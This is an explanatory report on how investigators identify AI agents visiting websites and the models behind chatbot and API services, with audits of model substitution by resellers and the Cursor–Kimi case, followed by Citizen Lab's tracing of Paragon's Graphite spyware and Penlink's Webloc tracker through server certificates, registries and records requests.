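The opening message helps identify the visitor's software because it lists the encryption methods the software supports, which vary between programs. Browser details include the screen size and the number of processor cores. ChatGPT's agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) found the same two values in separate tests, so they were not specific to one laboratory.

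The 99% figure is probably too high for an ordinary website. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, and real visitors use a much wider variety of computers. Wang and colleagues had a better comparison group, 56 students who mostly used their own computers. They also recorded how visitors behaved. The seven agents they tested moved the mouse pointer straight to where they clicked, while people moved it across the screen. Their program combined behaviour with browser details and made no mistakes on tasks like those it had trained on. On a new kind of task, its score fell to between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1.

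These methods are better at identifying an agent than at identifying who sent it. A cloud-based agent has a stable, recognisable set-up, but it connects from an address belonging to its provider or an intermediary. An agent on an official's own computer may connect from the ministry's address, which is evidence of who operates it, but it uses the official's ordinary browser and connection, so server records alone may not distinguish it from the official browsing by hand. A newsroom could add a script that records mouse movements and typing, but this would also monitor its human readers.

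## Identifying the model behind a service, 2024 to 2026

Unlike website owners, who have to wait for an AI agent to visit, anyone who can use a chatbot can question it as often as they like. Researchers have used such questions to identify the models behind chatbots and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs send requests to a model. Packet timing can also help identify a model, but only for someone who can record the traffic.

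Asking a model its name is not enough to identify it, because a firm can instruct its assistant to give a brand name, and the answer is sometimes made up.

If a service names its model, an investigator can check the claim by comparing the service with that model. Otherwise, the investigator has to work out which of many possible models the service uses. This is harder, mainly because the right model may not be among those tested, in which case the closest match will be wrong.

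### Checking a claimed model

Many firms rent out access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. A firm can save money by quantising the model, which means storing its parameters less precisely, or by serving a smaller one, and its customers can't see the difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a check that needs only the answers:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and as many from a trusted copy of the model.
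2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character. This is their similarity.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Compare this distance with what chance would produce.

The distance is

similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets,

where each term is an average. If the average similarity is 0.30 everywhere, the distance is zero. If it is 0.30 within each set but 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.10.

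Two sets of answers from the same model will also differ a little. To find out how much, a program can randomly split the combined answers to each prompt into two new sets and measure the distance again, repeating this hundreds of times. If hardly any of these distances are as large as the original, the two original sets probably come from different sources.

In trials on quantised and watermarked versions of five models, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It could therefore detect a text watermark without the secret key, but could not distinguish the watermark from other changes.

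In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which firms offer a particular model. The endpoints belonged to nine firms and all served versions of Llama. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta released: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The researchers had limited the false positive rate to 1%, so fewer than one of the 31 would be expected to fail by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers state that they did not share the work with any of the nine firms before publication.

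A difference in output does not prove that a firm swapped the model. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but the endpoint's answers mostly seemed less varied than the original model's, which a changed setting could explain.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, addressed another weakness, which is that a dishonest firm might notice someone asking the same question ten times and route those requests to the genuine model. Their test sends the service 100 ordinary questions once each, and sends each question 100 times to a trusted copy of the genuine model. For each answer, a program looks up how high the genuine model ranks each token among its possible next tokens, and combines these ranks into a score. For each question, it then calculates the fraction of the 100 reference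 scores that are lower than the service's score, so if 30 are lower, the result is 0.30. These fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the service is honest, but tend to bunch together if it uses another model.

The method requires the model's parameters, so it works only for open-weight models. On live services, it detected a difference from the reference for Llama at Nebius and Novita, but not for Gemma at Nebius or Mistral at Hugging Face. The earlier test gave the same results except on Mistral, where it reported a difference in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which had shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the earlier test reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

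### One-word answers as a fingerprint

Language models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. If an investigator knows how often each model gives each answer, a few answers can point to one of them. Here is an example with invented frequencies:

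| Question | The service's answer | How often model A gives it | How often model B gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a random number | 47 | 10% | 60% |
| Name a smell | Cinnamon | 10% | 60% |
| Name a bird | Sparrow | 50% | 50% |

Model A would give all three answers with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, and model B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. The answers are therefore 36 times as likely under B as under A. The bird answer doesn't affect this ratio, because both models say "sparrow" equally often. The ratio would still be 36 to 1 if the service ran a model C that is not in the table, because the calculation only compares A with B.

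Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, applied this method to 94 models and 96 questions, such as "Name a sound. Reply with one word only." To avoid multiplying many small numbers, a program adds up their logarithms. Each answer contributes

log [(times the model gave this answer + 0.1) / (answers collected from the model + 0.1 × V)],

where V is the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. Without the added 0.1, a single answer that a model had not given before would rule it out completely.

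Ten answers were enough to identify the exact model 54.5% of the time, 40 answers 92.5% of the time, and answers to all 96 questions 98.4% of the time. In a blind test, Parikh queried ten of the models under code names at another provider. The full set of questions identified all ten, and the best 20 questions identified eight.

Bruckner's study covered more models, 165, with ten tasks in each of four languages. To test claims that two sets of answers came from the same model, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with those of other models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. The error rate in a real audit could be higher. When Bruckner compared providers of the same model, the answers in 10 of 34 pairs differed more than those from some pairs of different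 models. Nobody knows how many of those 10 pairs involved an altered model and how many were false alarms.

The same study suggests what happens when the right model is missing from the list. Bruckner compared each model with the others and found that the closest match came from the same family, such as GPT or Llama, in only 59.5% of cases. That is well above the 18.4% expected by chance, but too low to identify even the family with confidence.

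### Gemma under Llama's name

In October 2026, Parikh used the one-word questions to audit 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers. The endpoints offered 13 open-weight models, and the audit cost $7.20. The answers matched the claimed model at 92 of the 96 endpoints.

The two audits measured different things, so this result is not directly comparable with the much worse one from 2024. An altered Llama can fail Gao and colleagues' test and still resemble Llama more than it resembles any other model. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other providers' endpoints for the same model, 22 of the 96 differed, including the four that had failed to match.

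One of the four was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, while Llama 4 Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. Parikh then checked the bills. Providers charge by the token, and model families split text into tokens differently, so the same message can produce different token counts.

| Message | Tokens billed by the suspect endpoint | By Gemma 4's own providers | By other Llama 4 Maverick providers |
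|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Asking it to quote its instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Asking for its name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Two of the model's three replies also identified it as Gemma 4. The provider, which Parikh does not name, responded that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint. The conclusion that the endpoint served Gemma is hard to dispute, because the fingerprint, the token counts and the model's replies all support it, and the token counts do not depend on the other two.

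The other three mismatches were less clear. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 behaved like the older Kimi K2, but so did genuine copies of K2.5 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which was the developer's own API.

### Resold access to closed models

OpenAI and Google do not sell access to their models everywhere, and some researchers cannot afford the official prices. Resellers claim to offer the same models but do not disclose how they obtain them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs" and identifies 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. If a reseller swapped the model, a paper may attribute its results to a model the researchers never used.

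The study tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers using LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

| Model sold | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
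| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason step by step | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another version of DeepSeek | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

Only four of the 11 matched another developer's model. Two matched a larger version of the model sold, a swap that a reseller has no obvious reason to make. The headline figure is therefore not the share of endpoints that cheated customers by substituting a cheaper model.

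The two GPT-5 endpoints also show the risk of trusting the model name a fingerprint produces. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which a model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly do. Gao and colleagues' test confirmed that the endpoints' answers differed from GPT-5's, at least on science questions. The endpoints may have run a model missing from the database, or GPT-5 with changed settings.

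To estimate how often the methods fail, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model as a substitute in 3% of tests and missed real substitutes in 5%. For the two-sample test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. At these rates, fewer than one of the 11 mismatches would be a false alarm, but the researchers chose all the substitute models in this trial themselves.

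A service can pass a fingerprint check and still perform worse than the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through each reseller, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had limited the model's reasoning to save money.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used obscure numerical facts to test whether resellers were serving the genuine model. They questioned the official model near the limits of its training and kept the questions that it answered consistently, whether right or wrong. A genuine copy should repeat the official model's mistakes, while another model will usually make different ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the official service's answers differed from its earlier ones on 4.3% of questions, while one reseller's answers differed from those same earlier answers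 on 47.9%.

Seven of 28 endpoints failed this test, six of them sold as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and with a false positive rate of up to 5%, one or two failures among 28 could be due to chance. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. Five of the cheaper versions failed, but only one of the more expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and quality, though their 24 endpoints were too few to rule one out.

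### Cursor's new model

In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, launched an AI model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on another company's model. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn intercepted the tool's traffic, much as Reversing.works had done with the Glovo app, and needed no statistical analysis. An intercepted request contained a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn read this as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, further trained with reinforcement learning.

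Developers sometimes leave an old model identifier in place, but in this case both companies confirmed what the identifier suggested. Cursor acknowledged the connection within hours, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. In a 20 March post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation" for Composer 2 and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor used the same base for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

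The discovery was possible only because Cursor had neglected to block this kind of interception. Fynn noted that the company had blocked it for its previous model, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

One-word questions probably would not have worked as well. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and later training can erase a fingerprint. Bruckner found that one of Nvidia's models, a documented descendant of Llama, answered more like Qwen than like any Llama model. Cursor also adds its own instructions and tool descriptions to each user's request, which could change the answers further.

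The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it, but it closely resembles the open-weight model Qwen3 235B. In Bruckner's data, the distance between the two was 0.141, almost the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two samples from a single model. Parikh found that each was the other's closest match among the 94 models. Both studies used OpenRouter to access the models, so they are not fully independent. Their results make a connection likely, but as Parikh points out, similar answers do not prove that one model came from the other. Without an identifier or an admission, the case against Writer is weaker than the one against Cursor.

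### Altered models, added instructions and mixed routing

Small alterations are hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues' test and the earlier one often detected when researchers had reduced a model's parameters to 4 bits each, but nearly always missed a reduction to 8 bits in Gemma and Mistral. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues detected it more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

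False alarms are the greater danger when a firm puts its own instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's message. Fang and colleagues ran 30 trials, with various system prompts and settings, on endpoints that served the model they claimed to. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 29 of the trials and LLMmap 19, while the Fang team's own obscure-facts method flagged none. Because the team chose the test conditions, another group should repeat the comparison. It still casts doubt on the LLMmap results for resellers, who may also add instructions. Parikh's one-word questions were less affected, and a short system prompt lowered their accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

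A provider can also send some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. In simulations, Fang and colleagues detected this 95% of the time once 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. When the substitute was of similar quality, the share had to reach 22% to 55%. The simulations assumed that the provider chose requests at random. A provider that sent only requests that looked like tests to the real model would be harder to detect. An intermediary can also mix models unintentionally. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten ordinary requests to OpenRouter for Llama 4 Maverick reached the endpoint that served Gemma.

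All the tests of a claimed model also need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, an investigator can download the parameters and run a copy. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's service, which may change without notice and may add text to the prompt. A one-line question sent to Grok 4.7 through OpenRouter used 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Parikh could not tell what the extra text was or whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

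A provider that knows the questions could also train a cheaper model to imitate the expected answers.

### Systems that outsiders cannot question

These methods suit the writing assistant because its customers can enter any text they like as many times as they like. Outsiders can't do this with most government systems. A welfare office's scoring model takes records from a database, face-recognition software takes pictures from cameras, and only staff can use an agency's internal chatbot.

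An investigator could try the one-word questions on a public body's website chatbot, but it may refuse anything unrelated to taxes or parking permits. Its system prompt and the official documents it consults would also affect the answers. A match would identify only the model behind that chatbot, and other offices in the same body may use different models.

Published documents are much less useful than a service's answers for identifying the model behind it. Bruckner cites work by Sun and colleagues in which a classifier attributed full chatbot responses to the right one of five models 97% of the time. The responses were unedited, and the researchers knew that one of the five models had written each one. An investigator examining a ministry's press release knows neither the prompt nor the list of possible models, and an official may have rewritten half the text.

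## Tracing government surveillance systems through their servers, 2025 and 2026

The servers behind a government system may respond when someone connects, even if outsiders cannot query the system itself, as with a welfare office's scoring model. In 2025 and 2026, Citizen Lab published two investigations that used such responses, official records and leaked documents to look for customers of two surveillance products, Graphite and Webloc. Graphite is phone spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon Solutions. Webloc tracks phones without installing anything on them, so investigators have no infected device to examine, which is also true of most hidden AI.

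### From one tip to Paragon

Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) starts with a tip from a collaborator about a single domain name. The server behind it returned several TLS certificates that its operator had signed instead of getting them from a recognised authority. The certificates also lacked some of the usual details, and their names followed an unusual pattern. The lab used these features as a fingerprint and found 150 matching certificates in the records of Censys, a company that scans the internet and stores the results. About half were in use, mostly on rented cloud servers, and the lab took the servers using them to be the machines that infected phones contact.

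Two of the cloud addresses had also returned a different kind of certificate. One, in Israel, returned both kinds between July and September 2023. The other returned the second kind about two months after the first, when someone else might have been renting the address. A search for the second kind found 47 certificates, each with a nearly identical counterpart. Many of the servers that returned them were connected through local telephone companies rather than hosted in a rented cloud, so the lab suspected that they were on the premises of Paragon and its customers.

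The evidence linking these fixed-line certificates to Paragon comes from a small range of Israeli addresses that returned them. In late 2020 and early January 2021, servers in that range had returned older certificates with names such as "dashboard" and "installerserver". Wherever the lab found a "dashboard" certificate, a page titled "Paragon" followed. The fixed-line certificates first appeared in the range on 21 January 2021, and in February one address returned both kinds of certificate at once. The lab then looked for other certificates named "installerserver" and found one from November 2019 that listed its organisation as "Graphite". Censys's data for that period are incomplete, so nobody knows which server used it.

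"Paragon" and "graphite" are ordinary words, and either alone would be a weak clue. But both appear in related certificates, some of them in the company's home country, which is much harder to explain as coincidence. Citizen Lab calls this strong circumstantial evidence, which seems right.

### Six countries and a police headquarters

The lab found fixed-line servers it suspected belonged to customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. Outside Israel, each server's code name began with the same letter as its country, such as "astra" in Australia, "cap" in Canada and "drt" in Denmark. This supports the assumption that each customer was in the same country as its server. The evidence is imperfect because one of the Singapore names, "stg", is also a common abbreviation for a staging server, which developers use for testing.

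At least 11 addresses at a data centre in Germany returned the same kind of certificate. Citizen Lab did not list Germany as a customer, because the names suggested that Paragon was renting the machines. Italy, which has admitted being a customer, did not appear in the results. The lab warns that no scanning service has a complete record and that some customers probably hid their servers.

The lab traced the Canadian server further through an internet registry, which listed the holder of its IP address as "Integrated Communications". Five other holders in Canada had the same name, all in Ontario and each with only 8 or 16 IP addresses. One was registered at the street address of the Ontario Provincial Police headquarters. The others' street addresses included what looked like a shared warehouse, a strip mall, a brewery and an apartment.

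The registry does not establish that the same organisation held both the spyware server's address and the one at police headquarters. A police force might register its internet connections under a dull name to conceal them, but several small firms might also share such a name. Court records show that the force had used another agency's spyware in a 2019 investigation, so it had a use for such a product, but they don't mention Paragon. Citizen Lab called the force a potential customer.

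### WhatsApp and BIGPRETZEL

Before publishing, the lab gave its map of the servers to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta said the details were pivotal to its own investigation. WhatsApp found and blocked a zero-click attack that it attributed to Paragon, and on 31 January 2025 it notified about 90 account holders it believed were targets. WhatsApp could examine attacks on its own service, which scans cannot reveal. But its attribution was not fully independent, because it had the lab's map.

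Citizen Lab then examined the Android phones of three Italians who had received the notification: the journalist Francesco Cancellato, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who co-founded a charity that rescues migrants at sea. It looked for a trace it called BIGPRETZEL, which it believes only Graphite leaves. Caccia's phone had the trace on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025, and Casarini's had it on one. WhatsApp confirmed it also associated BIGPRETZEL with Paragon. Citizen Lab has not said what the trace consists of, so other labs cannot repeat the test.

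The lab did not assume that the phone without the trace was uninfected, because Android logs are patchy and Graphite hides by loading itself into legitimate apps. Apple confirmed that the iPhone of David Yambio, an associate of Casarini and Caccia, showed signs of a spyware attack, but the lab did not attribute the attack to Paragon because it had no technical evidence linking the two.

| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Grade |
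|---|---|---|
| The cloud servers form one system | 150 certificates with the same oddities | Circumstantial, as the lab published no test of how often unrelated certificates match |
| The cloud and fixed-line servers are connected | One address returned both kinds of certificate in the same months | Strong |
| The system is Paragon's | "Paragon" pages, a "Graphite" certificate, Israeli addresses | Circumstantial, but several clues agree |
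| Paragon had customers in six countries | Local telephone lines and code names | Circumstantial |
| The Ontario police were a customer | A name shared with another entry in a registry | Circumstantial, and the weakest step |
| Someone used Graphite against WhatsApp users | WhatsApp's own investigation | Strong, though outsiders cannot check it |
| Graphite infected two Italian phones | BIGPRETZEL, which WhatsApp also links to Paragon | Strong, though the trace is secret |

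The infected phones are evidence that the servers were Paragon's, because the map helped WhatsApp find the attack. But the phones were in Italy, which was not one of the six suspected customers, so they do not confirm any of the six. They also do not show who carried out the attack. On 6 February 2025 the Italian government denied knowing about the affair. Six days later it admitted being a Paragon customer but denied that its intelligence services had spied on the known targets.

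Paragon's executive chairman told the lab that a summary of its findings contained "several inaccuracies", but that he could not specify them without more details. Deibert says in *Paragon's Spyware* that this answer "does not make sense".

Unlike in 2018, Citizen Lab published its server fingerprints, so anyone with access to Censys's data can rerun the searches. But the simplest searches return fewer matches as old certificates expire.

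### A tracker that leaves the phone alone

Many phone apps send advertising firms and data brokers the phone's location and an identifying number meant for advertisers. The American company Penlink buys this data and sells Webloc, a tool that lets customers draw an area on a map, see which phones were there and follow one of them. *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Webloc can show a phone's movements over the past 12 months, with hourly updates. Penlink (2026) told Citizen Lab that it is committed to complying with the law and is registered as a data broker in several jurisdictions.

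Webloc lets police track a person through ordinary apps, such as a weather app, so investigators have no equivalent of BIGPRETZEL to find on the phone. WhatsApp cannot warn the person either, because the tracking does not involve an attack on WhatsApp. Customers usually buy Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a program that searches social media and other websites. Tangles can recognise faces, and Penlink advertises it as powered by AI.

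Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) maps the servers of Cobwebs Technologies, the Israeli company that developed Webloc and Tangles and merged with Penlink in 2023. The researchers started with a tip from Amnesty's Security Lab and identified three domains. A certificate linked one to Cobwebs' address in Israel. The other two had no registered connection to the company, but many of their subdomains opened a login page with the Tangles logo.

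The three domains had 520 known subdomains, of which 284 still led to an internet address on 30 January 2026. About 115 displayed the login page, and the lab had high confidence that these belonged to Tangles. It classified most of the others by name, with medium confidence. Many names contained "tg", which a 2021 licensing document for an American government contract confirmed stood for Tangles. Five contained "wl", which the lab thought stood for Webloc.

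The lab counted 219 active servers, in 21 countries, that appeared to run a Cobwebs product. The United States had 126, the Netherlands 32, Singapore 17, Germany and Hong Kong 8 each, and the United Kingdom 7. The other 15 countries had between one and three each. Some server names contained numbers as high as 1704, so the lab did not consider the list complete.

### What seven British servers can show

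Citizen Lab warned that it did not know whether anyone was using the products on these servers, or whether the customers were in the same countries as the servers. Nearly three-quarters of the wider network of 298 servers ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which raises the same doubt about location as FinFisher's rented servers did. Local telephone lines and code names supported the locations on the Paragon map, but this map mostly lacked such evidence.

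There is slightly more reason to trust the British locations. Cobwebs promised in its sales material on the UK government's online marketplace that "UK datacentres are used for UK clients." If that was true, a British customer's data should be on a British server, but customers from other countries could have used British servers too.

The customer could also be a private company. Cobwebs had a product for banks, and Meineck (2026) reports in *Gefährliches Überwachungs-Werkzeug breitet sich aus* that Webloc itself has apparently been offered to companies, including the luxury group LVMH. None of the five servers with "wl" in their names was in the UK, so the seven British servers are evidence of Cobwebs products in the country, but not of Webloc specifically.

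The Hungarian case provides a partial check on the method. One of the "wl" names led to an address in Hungary from February 2022 until January 2026. *Orbán’s Spying Kit Revealed* (Panyi, 2026), an investigation for the news site VSquare, describes documents and intelligence sources indicating that Hungarian agencies started using Cobwebs products in early 2022, which closely matches the server's first appearance. But the agencies renewed their Webloc licences in March 2026, two months after the server disappeared from view, so a scan run only that month would have missed a paying customer.

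### Ninety-six records requests

Citizen Lab also sent 96 freedom of information requests about Webloc to public bodies in 14 countries and to six EU institutions. No government agency confirmed using it. Four Danish departments and Poland's national police said they had not bought it. The bodies contacted in Greece, Belgium, Italy, France and Bulgaria did not reply.

The lab asked 44 UK police forces, and all of them replied. Five said they held no relevant information, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny holding any. Gwent Police first confirmed that it held some and was considering whether to release it, but later would neither confirm nor deny holding any.

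The most interesting replies came from bodies that answered questions about Webloc's competitors but not about Webloc.

| Body | Reply about Webloc | Reply about rival products |
|---|---|---|
| UK Home Office | Would neither confirm nor deny | Held nothing on products from five vendors |
| Swedish Police Authority | Refused to answer | Did not use Babel Street's products |
| Europol, the EU police agency | Held documents but would not release them | Had no access to products from Babel Street or Rayzone |

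Citizen Lab believes these replies suggest the Home Office has had access to Webloc. Considering the Home Office separately from the police makes it easier to judge how strong that inference is.

### How much a refusal proves

Further requests revealed that the 39 police refusals were based on a standard response from a central unit of the National Police Chiefs' Council. A force with no connection to Webloc could therefore have sent the same reply as one that used it every day.

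If nine of the 44 forces had Webloc and the five denials were true, all nine would be among the 39 that refused. The chance that a particular refusing force had Webloc would be 9 in 39, or 23%, compared with 9 in 44, or 20%, before anyone asked. Whatever the real number of forces with Webloc, a refusal multiplies the chance by 44/39, or about 1.13, so it is almost useless as evidence about any one force.

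The Home Office's refusal is more informative, because the office was willing to say that it held nothing on Babel Street, ShadowDragon, Rayzone, Insanet and Intelos. If it always refuses when it has a product, the chance that it has Webloc is

starting chance / (starting chance + (1 − starting chance) × *r*),

where *r* is how often it refuses even though it has nothing. Five denials out of five suggest that *r* is low, but they are too few to establish it. With an *r* of 45%, the office would still have issued five denials in a row about once in 20 tries. If the starting chance was 20%, which is an invented figure, the refusal would raise it to 36% with an *r* of 45%, or to 71% with an *r* of 10%. The refusal is a good reason to investigate further but does not prove that the Home Office has Webloc.

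The calculation also assumes that the office handled all the questions the same way. The lab sent separate requests for different products, and the reply about Webloc came from the immigration enforcement unit. Officials may have had different habits, or someone may have considered Webloc a more sensitive subject than its rivals.

A public body may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information even when it has none. ICO (2026), a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator for records requests, concerns another case in which the Home Office gave this response. During the regulator's investigation, the Home Office changed its position and said it held no information. The regulator accepted that this was probably true.

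An agency could also hold documents about a product it never bought. At a conference in May 2025, one of Europol's data protection supervisors described an offer from an Israeli company, which he did not name, to get the agency any information it needed, by hacking if necessary. His office stopped the purchase.

Citizen Lab appealed against the Home Office's refusal in July 2025 and lost in February 2026, after the Home Office sent the regulator material in confidence. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision dated 19 February about "two IT products", is probably the result of this appeal, though it does not name the products. It holds that the Home Office was entitled to refuse, but does not reveal what information it had. Such refusals are not unusual for surveillance technology. Six weeks later, the First-tier Tribunal (2026) dismissed an appeal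 over the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny holding information on "through the wall" sensors.

An agency's refusal to answer can conceal a purchase, as it did in Austria. The interior ministry bought Tangles for €847,000 in December 2024 but would not tell Citizen Lab whether the contract included Webloc. A member of parliament put 34 questions about the two products to the interior minister, whose reply is dated 18 February (Karner, 2026). According to Citizen Lab, the ministry rejected the inquiry on similar grounds. Later that year, the ministry was confirmed as a Webloc customer. We can't infer from this case how often refusals conceal purchases, because agencies that refuse to answer but have bought nothing seldom receive a follow-up.

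### "Full AI" on a list of licences

The server map could not show whether a customer was using AI, because a login page establishes only that Tangles is present. Panyi explains that a customer can add an AI layer to Tangles, with functions such as face recognition and language processing. The lab did not log in, and the login page did not show which functions a customer had bought or switched on.

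The evidence about AI came from Hungarian licence documents, which list what the Special Service for National Security, an intelligence agency, bought in March 2026 for itself and its partner agencies. Hungary classifies its intelligence purchases, so a records request would not have produced these documents. VSquare reviewed them with the help of confidential sources, and Citizen Lab independently examined some of them.

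| Product | Licences | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tangles | Dozens | Searches social media and the web |
| CoAnalyst | Almost two dozen | Uses generative AI to answer questions about large sets of data |
| "Full AI" | Fewer than 10 | Understood to add face recognition, language processing and automated insights to Tangles |
| Webloc | 6 | Tracks phones through advertising data |
| Blockchain analysis | A few | Traces cryptocurrency payments |

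Panyi writes that "Full AI" is "understood to" mean this set of functions, which is weaker evidence than a definition from the contract. CoAnalyst is arguably better evidence, because Penlink sells it as a generative AI product and the agency bought more licences for it. Together, the two entries make it very likely that Hungarian agencies had AI tools they had not told the public about. If each licence covers one workstation, as Panyi says of Webloc, most of the Tangles workstations did not have the "Full AI" upgrade.

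Panyi's sources worried that the agencies could use the software to monitor journalists and the opposition, but they had no direct evidence that this had happened. The agency and the broker that supplied the licences did not respond to VSquare. Penlink disputed Citizen Lab's findings without giving details and did not deny selling to Hungary.

American records sometimes show how an agency used the products. Police in Tucson, Arizona, described their use of Tangles and Webloc in a report attached to a claim for state funding. They had bought the products for sex trafficking investigations but also used them to investigate stolen cigarettes and monitor protests. The Los Angeles police reported 136 queries of the Cobwebs system in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, but their report does not separate Webloc from Tangles. Citizen Lab counted the Bureau of Indian Affairs' police as a Webloc customer because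 a contract for the bureau requires the ability to track phones through their advertising numbers, although it never mentions Webloc.

Congress obtained similar evidence through a hearing and briefings. *ATF stops using controversial Webloc phone tracking tool after scrutiny* (Tau and Durkin Richer, 2026) reports that the head of ATF, the federal firearms agency, acknowledged at a hearing in May that the agency was buying phone location data. In later briefings, two lawmakers learned that ATF had used Webloc for more than 300 searches without a warrant. ATF then cancelled the contract, which it described as a pilot. Citizen Lab had found 126 servers in the United States, but its April report did not list ATF among Webloc's customers.

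### What Bloomberg confirmed

In early November 2026 Bloomberg published its own investigation. Meineck (2026) explains in *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen* that Bloomberg's reporters had seen Penlink training material and presentations and had spoken to seven current and former employees, who all spoke anonymously. This evidence came from inside the company, so it provides a check on Citizen Lab's work that does not depend on server locations.

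Bloomberg confirmed the United States, Hungary and Austria as customers and named security agencies in eight more countries. In Citizen Lab's summary, *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*, Mackay (2026) says that the findings align with the potential customers in the April report. However, the findings only partly match the server map.

| Country | Active product servers, early 2026 | Evidence of a Webloc customer |
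|---|---|---|
| United States | 126 | Contracts, official statements and Bloomberg |
| Netherlands | 32 | Bloomberg |
| Singapore | 17 | Bloomberg |
| Germany | 8 | Bloomberg |
| United Kingdom | 7 | Bloomberg |
| Mexico | 2 | Bloomberg |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | Bloomberg |
| Israel | 1 | Bloomberg |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | Bloomberg |
| Austria | 0 | Later confirmation and Bloomberg |
| Hungary | 0 | Licence documents and Bloomberg |
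| El Salvador | 0 | Leaked proposal and press reports, for 2021 |

Servers were present in eight of these 12 countries and in 13 countries that are not in the table. Some of those 13 may have customers that nobody has reported. Most of the servers seem to run Tangles, which a customer can buy without Webloc. Colombia's public prosecutor, for example, has Tangles licences. On present evidence, someone who used the map as a list of countries with Webloc customers would be wrong about 13 of the 21 countries on it and would miss four others.

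For Germany, Bloomberg named the "German Federal Police". This is the usual English name of the Bundespolizei, but Meineck notes that it could also mean the Bundeskriminalamt, another federal force. Neither force answered questions. The interior ministry replied that disclosing whether its agencies use particular software would reveal how they work. The ministry gives this reply whether or not they use the software, so the reply neither supports nor weakens Bloomberg's claim.

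Mackay lists the UK without naming an agency. Bloomberg's finding makes it more likely that at least one of the British refusals came from a customer, but it does not show whether the customer was the Home Office, one of the 39 police forces or a body that Citizen Lab never asked.

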